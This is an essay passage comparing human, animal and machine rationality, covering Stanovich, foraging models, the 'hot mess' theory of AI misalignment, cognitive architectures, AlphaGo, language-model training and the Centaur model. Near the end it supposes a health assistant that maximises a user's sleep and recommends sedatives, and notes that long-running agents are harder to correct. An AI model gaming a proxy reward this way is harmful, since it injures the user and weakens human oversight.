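People read more context into a choice than other animals do. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl because taking it would be rude, but takes an apple when there are two. No stable ranking of "apple" and "no apple" produces both choices. A hungry monkey would take an apple both times, so its choices would be consistent.

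Responders in the ultimatum game also react to context when they refuse an offer they think is unfair. Stanovich cites a 2006 experiment in which Daria Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the right prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. People then accepted more low offers. Accepting a low offer, as the selfish agent in textbooks would, seems to take less mental processing here than refusing it.

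People also value options for what they symbolise. Someone may refuse $1,000 for her wedding ring even though a jeweller would sell her an identical one for $300. If only the gold mattered, she would be giving up $700. An animal that valued things only for their use would make the trade.

People even judge their own desires. Stanovich describes a smoker, John, who would rather smoke than not but wishes he preferred not to. If S is smoking, N is not smoking and x ≻ y means that John prefers x to y, then

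S ≻ N, but (N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N)

John might pay for a course to help him stop smoking on Monday and buy cigarettes on Tuesday, so he spends money on both quitting and smoking, like the pizza eater in the money pump. He can also ask himself whether he endorses his wish to stop. If he does, he has a further reason to change, perhaps by staying out of smoky bars. As far as anyone knows, a rat that likes nicotine does not evaluate that preference.

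Few people would give up these abilities to become more consistent. A post on the forum LessWrong, *New paper from Keith Stanovich*, concludes that people break the axioms partly because they are rational. The apple and ring examples are also weak evidence of incoherence, because both people's choices are consistent once "taking the last apple" and "selling my wedding ring" count as outcomes. A similar change of description made sense of the traveller who flew to Paris and back. It helps less with John, whose two wishes conflict however an observer describes them.

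### Three meanings of rationality

Kacelnik argued in 2006 that debates about animal rationality mix up three meanings of "rational". The pigeons in the Monty Hall problem rate differently under each meaning.

| Meaning | What it requires | The pigeons |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Beliefs and desires that give good reasons for the choice | Showed no sign of working out the odds |
| Economic | Choices consistent enough to maximise some utility function | Came close to always choosing the better key |
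| Biological | Behaviour that maximises fitness, the success of the animal's genes compared with rival genes | Unknown, since more grain in a laboratory need not mean more descendants |

Zilhão uses these meanings to reconstruct Stanovich's argument:

1. Natural selection makes biological rationality common.
2. In animals with simple minds and simple surroundings, economic rationality easily follows from it.
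3. People are also products of natural selection, but they often lack economic rationality.
4. What sets people apart is the complexity of their thinking and their world.
5. This complexity therefore breaks the link between biological and economic rationality.

The argument resembles a controlled experiment, in which two cases differ in one factor and in the result. Zilhão denies that the link ever existed in simple animals, and if he is right, the argument fails. He grants that a perfect maximiser of fitness is economically rational by definition, because it maximises something. But researchers observe choices between foods, not fitness, and several species have made inconsistent choices that may still serve their fitness. Researchers can usually make such choices count as consistent by redefining the problem or the utility function. Zilhão warns that doing this every time makes the claim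 of economic rationality trivial. Shah made the same complaint about the coherence arguments.

The nematode *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with about 300 nerve cells, gives a more direct test of whether simplicity brings consistency. According to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, the worms pass a revealed preference test when they choose what to eat. However, *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes worms that preferred one odour to a second and the second to a third, but the third to the first. Unlike the company board's cycle, this one did not come from pooling individuals with different tastes. The result shows that a very simple nervous system can violate transitivity. It doesn't show how often worms are inconsistent, because the experimenters had to search for doses that produced the cycle reliably.

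Zilhão concludes that birds, rats and chimpanzees are no more rational than people. This is too strong for some tasks, since the pigeons won more often than the students. But his criticism of the general claim that animals are more rational is sound, and it leaves Stanovich's three reasons as explanations only of particular human choices, such as refusing an unfair offer.

Training may explain some of the remaining differences. *The roots of rationality*, by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, reports that people make more errors when they read a description of a problem and answer once than when they can practise with feedback. Animals nearly always practise with feedback. A comparison that gives a pigeon thousands of trials and a person one written description therefore measures the effects of training as well as species.

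### Inherited biases

The philosopher Bence Nanay claims that humans are the most irrational animals. Testing this claim would require giving many species the same tasks, but no other animal can attempt some of the problems on which people do worst, such as the selection task. The psychologists Laurie Santos and Alexandra Rosati argue instead that people inherited many of their biases from ancestors they share with other primates.

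Many other species make errors in their choices too. In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues cite evidence that an extra option can distort the choices of even slime moulds, which have no brain. They infer that biases have deep evolutionary roots. But two species can share a bias without inheriting it from a common ancestor.

Closely related species can differ in their attitudes to risk, for example. De Petrillo and Rosati (2021), in *Variation in primate decision-making under uncertainty*, report that chimpanzees gamble more than bonobos, their sister species, in matched tasks. Capuchins resemble chimpanzees in this respect more than they resemble their own closer relatives. De Petrillo and Rosati attribute the pattern to diet, because chimpanzees and capuchins both depend on food that varies by season and place, whereas bonobos have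 a steady supply of plants.

Contrast effects also appear in some species but not others. A honeybee that expects a 50% sugar solution is more likely to abandon a 20% solution than a bee that has only ever had 20%. Fawcett and colleagues list similar findings in bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, chickens or pigeons. Inheritance from a single ancient ancestor would not produce this pattern unless many species had since lost the effect.

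The origin of a bias affects whether to expect it in a machine. If several lineages evolved the bias separately in response to the same problem, a machine that learns to solve that problem might acquire it too. There is no particular reason to expect a machine to share a bias that evolved once and that people inherited.

### How selection can favour a broken axiom

A forager that is good at staying alive can have cyclic preferences. Fawcett and colleagues describe the mechanism, which depends on options remaining available from one day to the next. Suppose an animal needs one meal in the next two days and forages each day until it finds one.

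| Place | Chance that a predator kills it | Chance of a meal if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Thicket | 0% | 30% |
| Edge of the wood | 10% | 50% |
| Open field | 15% | 100% |

If only the thicket and the edge are available, an animal that finds nothing today should try the edge tomorrow, where its chance is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. Its overall chances of survival are therefore:

- thicket today: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 61.5%
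- edge today: 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 65.3%

The field changes this calculation because an animal that finds nothing today can go there tomorrow and survive with a chance of 85%.

| Places available on both days | Thicket today | Edge today | Field today | Best choice today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thicket and edge | 61.5% | 65.3% | – | Edge |
| Thicket and field | 89.5% | – | 85% | Thicket |
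| Edge and field | – | 83.3% | 85% | Field |
| All three | 89.5% | 83.3% | 85% | Thicket |

The animal prefers the edge to the thicket, the thicket to the field and the field to the edge. When the field is added to the choice between the edge and the thicket, the animal also switches from the edge to the thicket, even though it does not visit the field that day. It can start somewhere safe because it has the field as a fallback. In every row, it makes the choice that gives it the best chance of survival. Its preferences over complete two-day plans are consistent, and only an observer who records single days will see a violation.

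McNamara, Trimmer and Houston show in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that an animal can violate transitivity even without predators, simply by maximising its rate of feeding. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares the animal to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. House B may be the better buy when only A and B are for sale, but a third house can make A the better buy, because the houses take different lengths of time to finish.

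In a laboratory, the options on one trial usually give no information about the next. Fawcett and colleagues suggest that animals may respond as if they did, because outside the laboratory current options often do give information about future ones. *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) supports this kind of explanation with an experiment on starlings. The birds preferred an option with a lower chance of food if it let them find out straight away whether food was coming, although they could do nothing with the information.

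Such a preference would help a bird that could act on the information. Suppose a hunter needs 2 minutes to find prey and 10 minutes to chase it. One kind of prey gets away 80% of the time, but the hunter can tell immediately when a chase will fail and give up. Each attempt then takes an average of 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 minutes, or 20 minutes per catch. Another kind gets away only half the time, but the hunter has to finish every chase to find out, so each catch takes an average of 24 minutes. If the hunter also had to finish every chase of the first kind, as the starlings had to sit through every delay, each catch would take 60 minutes. The starlings showed no strong preference for the less likely food when the information came just before the outcome, which would be too late to save a hunter any time.

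The starling result is more convincing than the model alone because the explanation predicted when the preference should disappear. Rival explanations, such as the differences in hunger that Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Kacelnik discuss in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, may still account for other cases. Fawcett and colleagues propose a wider test of their theory, which predicts that some biases should be stronger in species that live on short-lived food found in dense clumps, such as fruit or nectar, than in grazing animals.

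### When adaptation produces rationality

Natural selection can also favour the axioms. Bhui and colleagues note that theorists have derived both the classic axioms of choice under risk and Bayes' rule from evolutionary models. Biological rationality therefore leads to economic rationality under some conditions. Bhui and colleagues also examine six processes that adapt behaviour and find that each fails in characteristic ways.

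| Process | Works well when | Tends to fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | The agent understands its situation and its own abilities | It misjudges causes or is overconfident |
| Learning | Feedback is prompt and complete | Feedback is late, missing or misleading |
| Development | Early life resembles later life | Conditions change after the most sensitive years |
| Market selection | Agents gain by doing the opposite of others | Agents gain by doing the same as others |
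| Cultural evolution | People copy what succeeds but keep experimenting | Copying crowds out new ideas |
| Genetic evolution | Individuals differ in heritable traits that affect reproduction | The environment changes too fast |

The conditions on markets weaken the argument that competition will make AI systems coherent. Suppose ten players each name a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. If all of them are rational and know it, they choose 0. But if two careless players choose 60, the best number for the other eight is about 17. The rational players move towards the careless ones because each gains by staying close to the crowd. The incentive is reversed in a market with room for only a few firms. When careless firms rush in, careful ones stay out, and the total number of firms ends up near what it would be if all of them were rational.

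Most of these conditions are about an agent's surroundings more than its intelligence, so forecasting how coherent an AGI will be requires knowing what feedback it learned from and who it competes with, as well as how capable it is.

### A survey of intelligence and coherence

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) extended the comparison between species to machines. He proposed the "hot mess theory", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. If the theory is correct, a highly intelligent AI is more likely to fail by working against itself than by pursuing a wrong goal with perfect consistency, as many people fear. He expects the resulting harm to look more like industrial accidents than a takeover.

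Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by asking 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them together listed 60 animals and other organisms, people, institutions and machine learning models. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The instructions defined coherence in several ways, including how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour and how far it avoided undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein shuffled the lists, did not tell anyone his hypothesis and asked each person about only one of the two qualities.

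The raters judged more intelligent living creatures to be less coherent, and did the same for institutions and machine learning models. They also judged the models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, which suggests that they understood the question differently.

Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot study and lists several weaknesses. The sample was small, and its members had similar backgrounds and gave opinions instead of measuring anything. They may also have mistaken behaviour they did not understand for incoherence. For example, a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people can explain less of what it does.

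Commenters on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the LessWrong version of his essay, suspected that the raters had confused coherence with simplicity. An oak tree seems coherent because its behaviour is easy to describe. But a thirsty rat would pull a lever to get water and a thirsty oak would not, so the rat is arguably better at pursuing a goal.

The commenter who gave the example of the oak also pointed out that choosing well-known institutions could have produced the trend among them. Suppose there are 100 institutions, with 25 in each combination of intelligent or not and coherent or not. If only those with at least one of these qualities become well known, a survey of well-known institutions will include 75. Half of the intelligent ones in the survey will be coherent, compared with all of the unintelligent ones, even though the two qualities are unrelated among all 100. This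 objection applies less well to the animals and plants.

Measurements of people do not support the trend either. In the Dutch study, people with more education or higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were slightly more consistent. But the study looked at choices between two accounts, while the raters judged whole lives, so the study and the raters may not have assessed the same quality.

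Even if the trend is real, it would not necessarily make powerful AI less dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while that share falls from 80% to 40%, effectiveness still rises from 8 to 40. One commenter made the same point by noting that people kill vast numbers of amoebas with bleach and soap, even if their own lives are incoherent.

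Sohl-Dickstein proposed replacing the raters' opinions with measurements, such as how much a model's performance varies with small changes to the task or to the random seed used in training. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) followed the survey with experiments on AI models.

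## Systems built on each model

Experiments on people and animals show how existing minds reason, but not what happens when engineers copy or ignore those minds. Engineers have done both since the 1950s, and how their systems have performed is evidence of how well the human model and the rational-agent model work as designs. The evidence is uneven because the systems also differ in funding, computing power and the difficulty of their tasks.

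### Soar and ACT-R

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes that a program uses for every task, while the program's knowledge changes from task to task. The two oldest and most widely used are Soar and ACT-R. Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that Soar dates from the early 1980s and takes its structure from the human mind.

Soar divides memory much as psychologists do. Working memory holds the current situation and goals, procedural memory holds skills, semantic memory holds facts and episodic memory holds past experiences. In Laird's example, an agent is told to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down and report when it last saw the sister of the person the new word names. A visual module rotates the word and recognises "MOM", semantic memory supplies the identity of the mother's sister, and episodic memory supplies when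 the agent last saw her.

Soar chooses its actions in repeated cycles. When it builds a tower of toy blocks, a cycle runs as follows:

1. Rules propose every relevant move, such as taking a loose block off a stack.
2. Other rules compare the proposals and might reject any move that dismantles the finished part of the tower.
3. If this leaves a clear favourite, Soar makes that move.
4. If it does not, Soar treats the choice as a new problem and may simulate each move or search its memories.
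5. Soar stores the solution as a new rule, so that it can decide at once next time.

The last step, called chunking, reproduces the way people get faster with practice. The cycle also avoids, in practice, the regress of deciding how long to think, because Soar deliberates only when its rules fail to settle a choice.

In 1997, a Soar system called TacAir-Soar flew every American fixed-wing aircraft in a simulated war that ran for 48 hours without a break, according to *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and Nielsen, 1998). *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) reports that the system's knowledge covered more than 450 subtasks. Programmers had to write that knowledge as rules. Soar has also controlled more than 20 kinds of real robot, and it can hold millions of items in its memories while still reacting at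 least as fast as a human.

Laird rated Soar on 15 capabilities that he thinks a general agent needs, giving it a "yes" for 8, a "partial" for 5 and a "no" for 2 (a sense of self and common-sense knowledge). He added that a stricter judge would change many of the yeses to partials, because an ability that one Soar agent has demonstrated is not necessarily available to the others. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) finds the same gap between theory and working agents in many other architectures. After 40 years of work, Laird most regrets the lack of an agent that can start from some innate knowledge and teach itself a wide range of tasks. The best attempt, Rosie, learns games and chores from a human instructor but makes little progress without close guidance.

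ACT-R has a different purpose, which is to explain human behaviour in detail. It grew out of a model of memory that the psychologist John Anderson helped to publish in 1973, and memory is still its strongest part. Leaving aside the effects of context, it gives each memory an activation of

B = ln Σ t^(−0.5)

where the sum runs over every past use of the memory and t is the time since that use. The time needed to recall the memory is proportional to e^(−B). Suppose someone used one fact an hour ago, and another fact 1, 4 and 9 hours ago. The sums are 1 and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83, so the second fact should take about 55% as long to recall.

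Anderson chose this rule partly because it fits experiments and partly because it keeps the most useful memories within reach. He and Lael Schooler showed in 1991 that words in newspaper headlines reappear in a pattern similar to the one the rule assumes. *ACT-R* (Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury, 2019) explains that Anderson used optimality to choose between possible mechanisms when behaviour alone did not show which was right. The best-known model of human cognition is therefore based partly on the ideal agent, much as resource-rational analysis is.

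More than 1,100 publications have used or developed ACT-R. One ACT-R model drives a simulated car and predicts how much dialling a phone will disrupt the driving. Researchers have also matched ACT-R's parts to regions of the brain. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) notes that ACT-R predicts how the relative size and timing of brain activity change between conditions, although researchers still fit the shape of the response for each region.

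ACT-R's early versions also led to tutoring software, which gives the human model a practical test. Cognitive Tutor uses a detailed model of how students think through algebra to decide what each student needs. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale* describes a trial that randomly assigned 54 high schools and 68 middle schools either to the tutor's curriculum or to their existing one. Scores did not differ significantly in the first year. In the second, high schools with the tutor scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, enough to lift an average student to the 58th percentile. The gain in middle schools was similar but not statistically significant.

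In *One Click Away* (2026), a tutor based on a language model had a smaller effect, 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Students used it in remedial sessions rather than as part of a full curriculum, so comparing the two trials doesn't show which design is better. Cognitive Tutor's success supports using the human model to predict people, which is different from using it to build AGI.

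ACT-R and Soar both give different memories different jobs, as the human mind does, but engineers who want performance drop the human limits. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, explains that ACT-R restricts working memory to a fixed set of small buffers, which makes it resemble human short-term memory. Engineers who apply ACT-R to practical problems often have to add buffers for the task. Soar sets no limit, which makes complex agents easier to build but human lapses of memory harder to reproduce.

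### Evidence in NARS

Pei Wang's NARS, the reasoning system that assumes it never has enough knowledge or resources, takes less of its structure from psychology. Instead of labelling a statement true or false, it records how much evidence it has for and against. If w is the total amount of evidence and w⁺ is the positive part, then

frequency: f = w⁺ / w

confidence: c = w / (w + k)

The constant k is usually 1. Frequency measures how far the evidence supports the statement. Confidence measures how well the frequency would withstand new evidence, and it approaches 1 without ever reaching it. To choose between actions, NARS combines the two into an expectation:

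e = c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5

Suppose the statement is that trains on a certain line run on time.

| Trains on time | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

A single punctual train gives a perfect frequency but low confidence, so NARS's expectation for that line is no higher than for a line with four punctual trains out of five. NARS adds separate bodies of evidence about the same statement. If a passenger has seen 8 of 10 trains run on time and a friend reports that only 1 of 5 other trains did, the combined evidence is 9 punctual trains out of 15, which gives a frequency of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.94.

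Abdel-Fattah and colleagues, including Wang, applied this scheme to the selection task, in which people choose which of four cards, showing D, K, 3 and 7, to turn over to check whether every card with a D has a 3 on the back. The D card always provides evidence, for or against. The 3 card may provide positive evidence, the 7 card may provide negative evidence and the K card provides none. A system with ample resources would therefore turn over D, 3 and 7. One short of resources may overlook some of the evidence. According to the 2012 paper, D is the easiest card to recognise as relevant and 7 the hardest. As resources shrink, the system first drops 7, leaving D and 3, and then drops 3, leaving D alone. These are the two most common human answers.

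In the Linda problem, NARS judges how well Linda fits a category partly by the properties they share. Suppose it associates five properties with bank tellers and eight with feminist bank tellers, and Linda has one of the five and four of the eight. The frequencies are 0.2 and 0.5 and the expectations are 0.25 and 0.5, so NARS rates "feminist bank teller" as the better fit, as most people do.

### Whether matching people vindicates them

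Abdel-Fattah and colleagues draw a bold conclusion from these results. Their argument has four steps:

1. Classical logic and probability theory assume that a reasoner has enough knowledge and resources for the problem.
2. People in ordinary life do not, so a standard for them should drop the assumption.
3. NARS drops the assumption and gives the answers that people give.
4. The answers therefore expose the limits of the traditional standards and are not human errors.

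The first two steps are reasonable, and they resemble the case for bounded optimality. The fourth does not follow from the third, because reproducing an answer does not justify it. The pocket calculator gives 0.9999999 instead of 1 because of its limits, but its answer is still wrong. The 2012 paper itself accepts that similarity to human behaviour is a test for descriptive models, not normative ones.

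Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson nearly concede this in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*. They hold that builders of AGI should copy a human process only if they can justify it as normative. The justification must then come from NARS's principles, which do not clearly support the common answers.

With ample resources, NARS would choose D, 3 and 7, but few of Wason and Shapiro's students did. The majority chose D and 3 or D alone, so by NARS's own standard they overlooked relevant evidence, and a shortage of resources is a weak excuse when there are only four cards. The paper also asserts that 7 is the hardest card without calculating the effort each card requires, so a critic could suspect that the order of difficulty comes from the human results it is supposed to explain.

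The scheme also answers a different question from the one Wason and Shapiro asked, which was whether the rule was true of these four cards. Suppose all three cards are turned over, and the D has a 3 behind it, the 3 has a D and the 7 has a D. The 7 is a counterexample, so the rule is false. NARS, however, would have two pieces of positive evidence and one of negative, and would give the rule a frequency of 0.67.

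Students who chose D and 7 also had higher test scores on average, which would be odd if the standard were wrong. NARS is also one of many theories that fit the selection task. Stenning and van Lambalgen, for example, explain the usual choices by how people interpret conditional sentences. If theories with different standards reproduce the same answers, matching those answers cannot establish which standard is right.

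The 2012 argument is stronger as advice to designers. A machine that has to judge whether trains run on time will never observe every train, so it should count confirmations as well as exceptions and keep its conclusions open to revision. Abdel-Fattah and colleagues also describe a second system, HDTP, which reasons by analogy. It handles the selection task when the rule concerns under-age drinking, because it can match the problem to a familiar situation, but it has no such match when the cards show letters and numbers. This plausibly explains why people do better with the drinking rule, and it might give an engineer a reason to have a machine use analogies, but it gives no reason to reproduce the failures.

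### Go with and without human games

The game of Go allowed a nearly controlled comparison between imitating people and pursuing a goal directly. David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the first AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). They trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. They then improved the program by having it play against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

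AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues presented in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), used no human games. It started with random play and repeated four steps:

1. The network looks at a position and estimates how promising each move is (p) and who will win (v).
2. A search explores the likeliest continuations and produces better estimates for the moves (π).
3. The program plays out the game on the basis of these searches and records the result (z), which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
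4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.

The training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a)

where a runs over the possible moves, plus a small penalty that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. Each round of search is a little better than the network that guided it, so the network always has a slightly stronger player to learn from.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. That score exaggerates the effect of removing human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Another version, AlphaGo Master, had much the same design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used some hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11.

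In the most informative test, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's solely to predict the moves of human experts. This network resembled experts more closely, predicting their moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did. It also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from humans. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, a simple chasing sequence that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

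A program that learns largely without people can play far above the human level on average and still lose to a strategy that amateurs can beat. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against KataGo, which learned mainly by self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but lost to human amateurs.

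Go is also unusually suited to self-play because the program can simulate any game perfectly and determine the winner with certainty. AlphaGo Zero received the rules, whereas AIXI, the ideal agent in Hutter's equation, would have to infer them. Human data proved much more valuable in StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information and an enormous range of actions. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) reports that the AlphaStar system, which first trained on recorded human games, was far weaker without them.

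### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton saw Go as one case of a general pattern. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which helps at first but later limits progress. He held that breakthroughs then come from general methods, chiefly search and learning, that improve as computers get cheaper. His other examples were chess, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods in the 1970s.

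The reasoning depends on how long the advantage of built-in knowledge lasts. Suppose this knowledge helps a specialised method as much as an eightfold increase in computation would, and affordable computing power doubles every 18 months. If the general method can use the extra power and the specialised one cannot, the advantage disappears after three doublings, or four and a half years. It may last much longer if data is scarce or the general method stops improving.

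TacAir-Soar fits Sutton's pattern, since each new mission needed more hand-written knowledge. But Sutton's examples count more heavily against building in human knowledge of a subject than against building in structure that makes learning easier. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that successful vision systems owe much to a structure that people chose. Convolutional networks apply the same detector to every part of an image, so they do not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. AlphaGo Zero also used a convolutional network.

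In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues argued for building human-like structure into AI. In their view, people learn quickly because they start with a basic grasp of objects and of other people's goals, build causal models and combine familiar parts in new ways. The Go champion Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000 games in his life, while AlphaGo Zero played almost a hundred times as many in three days.

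"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" used Frostbite as one of its main examples. In this Atari video game, a player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. DeepMind's DQN system practised each game for the equivalent of about 924 hours, while a professional tester had about two hours. DQN still scored less than a tenth of the human result at Frostbite. Later versions came close to the tester's score, but with the same amount of practice as DQN.

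Lake and colleagues could also cite a working system, a program that Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum built in 2015. It represents a handwritten character as a sequence of pen strokes. The program was given one example of each of 20 unfamiliar characters and had to match a new drawing to the right one. It made errors on 3.3% of trials, compared with 4.5% for people and 13.5% for a standard deep network. Because it started with prior information about how people draw characters with strokes, it needed much less data.

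General methods have since come to need less data too. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, which learns its own model of each game and uses it to plan. After two hours of play per game, its median score across 26 games was slightly above the human level. No one had programmed it with human ideas about objects or goals, so a system can learn efficiently from limited data without them. But at Frostbite it still scored less than a tenth of what people did.

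The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. Sutton's claim is about which methods win in the long run as computing power grows, while Lake and colleagues' is about how much an agent can learn from limited experience, which matters when data is expensive or mistakes are dangerous. In a laboratory or a hospital, an AGI may need to learn from a few trials because it cannot repeat them five million times, as it could with a game.

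### Human text, then reward

Language models complicate the lesson because they rely on general learning and vast computation, yet get most of their initial knowledge from people. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. Developers then train it on example answers and people's ratings, and reward it for correct solutions to problems that a program can check. People contribute through the data, which can carry their biases, rather than by designing the model's memory from psychology, as in Soar. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi contrast this with symbolic systems, where bias enters through the rules that people write.

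Sutton has not treated language models as clear support for his argument. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in large amounts of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy replied in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that animals do not start from nothing either. Evolution gives a newborn zebra most of what it needs to run, and he regards training on text as a crude substitute for evolution.

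DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), shows how the two stages interact. DeepSeek took a model already trained on text and rewarded it for correct answers, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. The model also began to mix languages and write reasoning that was hard to read, so DeepSeek added some written examples to its successor's training.

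The model did not start from scratch, although its name recalls AlphaGo Zero. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tested how much the rewards had added in several models of this type. The models trained with rewards did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given many attempts. This suggests that the rewards mostly made the models more likely to use solutions they could already reach. The finding applies to the models and training methods available at the time, and longer training on more varied problems might produce new solutions.

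The current form of the dispute comes from Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI is running short of useful human data and that imitation cannot take it beyond what people know. An agent trained on human reasoning from a thousand years ago might have explained the physical world in religious terms, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. To discover that an accepted idea is false, an agent has to act on the world and observe the results.

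Silver and Sutton therefore want agents that learn continuously over months or years from rewards based on the measurable consequences of their actions. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a science agent from the strength of a new material. They object to rewards based only on a person's opinion of a proposed action, because an agent trained this way cannot find a better plan than the person can recognise. People would still choose the goal and could correct the reward if they were unhappy with the agent's behaviour.

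AlphaProof is a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by trial and error. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that a system can learn from experience to go far beyond the examples it started with, but weaker evidence that a system can do without people, because AlphaProof began as a language model and worked largely on problems that people had written.

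Most goals also lack anything as reliable as a proof checker. A health assistant that maximises hours of sleep could recommend sedatives, and a user might take years to discover the harm. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents that think less like humans may be harder to interpret, and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. A design that outperforms the human model may be harder to predict or correct.

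### Centaur

Much of the field tries to go beyond human data, but Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) used the same technology to imitate people more faithfully. Their *Nature* paper, *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*, presents Centaur. They made it by training Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, to predict people's choices in psychological experiments.

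The data came from 160 experiments with more than 60,000 participants, who made over 10 million choices. Binz and colleagues wrote out each experiment in words, including the instructions and what each participant saw and chose. They left the original model's parameters fixed and trained additional ones equal to about 0.15% of the total. The training counted only errors in predicting human choices, so it did not push Centaur toward the best answer when people usually chose a worse one.

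Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not seen better than Llama did, and better than established psychological models in all but one of the experiments where a comparison was possible. Its average advantage over those models was about 0.13 in log-likelihood per choice, which means it gave people's actual choices roughly 14% more probability (e^0.13 ≈ 1.14). It also did well when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a task, added a third option to a task with two, or tested it on logical reasoning problems unlike those in its training.

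Predicting each choice from a participant's earlier ones is easier than behaving like a participant from start to finish. Binz and colleagues therefore had Centaur do some tasks on its own, and report that its scores and exploration resembled those of people. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues agree that Centaur predicts well, but find that it behaves systematically differently from people when it generates its own choices.

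In *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues question whether Centaur explains anything. They found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven, and that it would produce reaction times of a millisecond. A model with the limits of human memory and the human body would fail at both tasks. ACT-R predicts choices less accurately than Centaur across so many tasks, but its theory includes limits on memory and speed, which explain why it would fail where people do.

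Another criticism is that Centaur may predict choices without understanding the task. *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* (2025) describes tests that removed the task instructions or replaced them with a command to give a particular letter. In several cases, Centaur still predicted the recorded choices better than psychological models did, although anyone who understood the new command would have obeyed it. A model can make such predictions from a record of earlier choices. If a participant has picked the left-hand option nine times out of ten, the model can predict the same choice again without any information about what the options are.

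The criticisms weaken Centaur as a theory of the mind more than as a tool. Binz and colleagues used it to improve a simple model of how people choose between two products rated by several experts. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the simple model did not, then revised the model to cover them. The revised model is a rule that a person can read, and it predicted choices about as well as Centaur.

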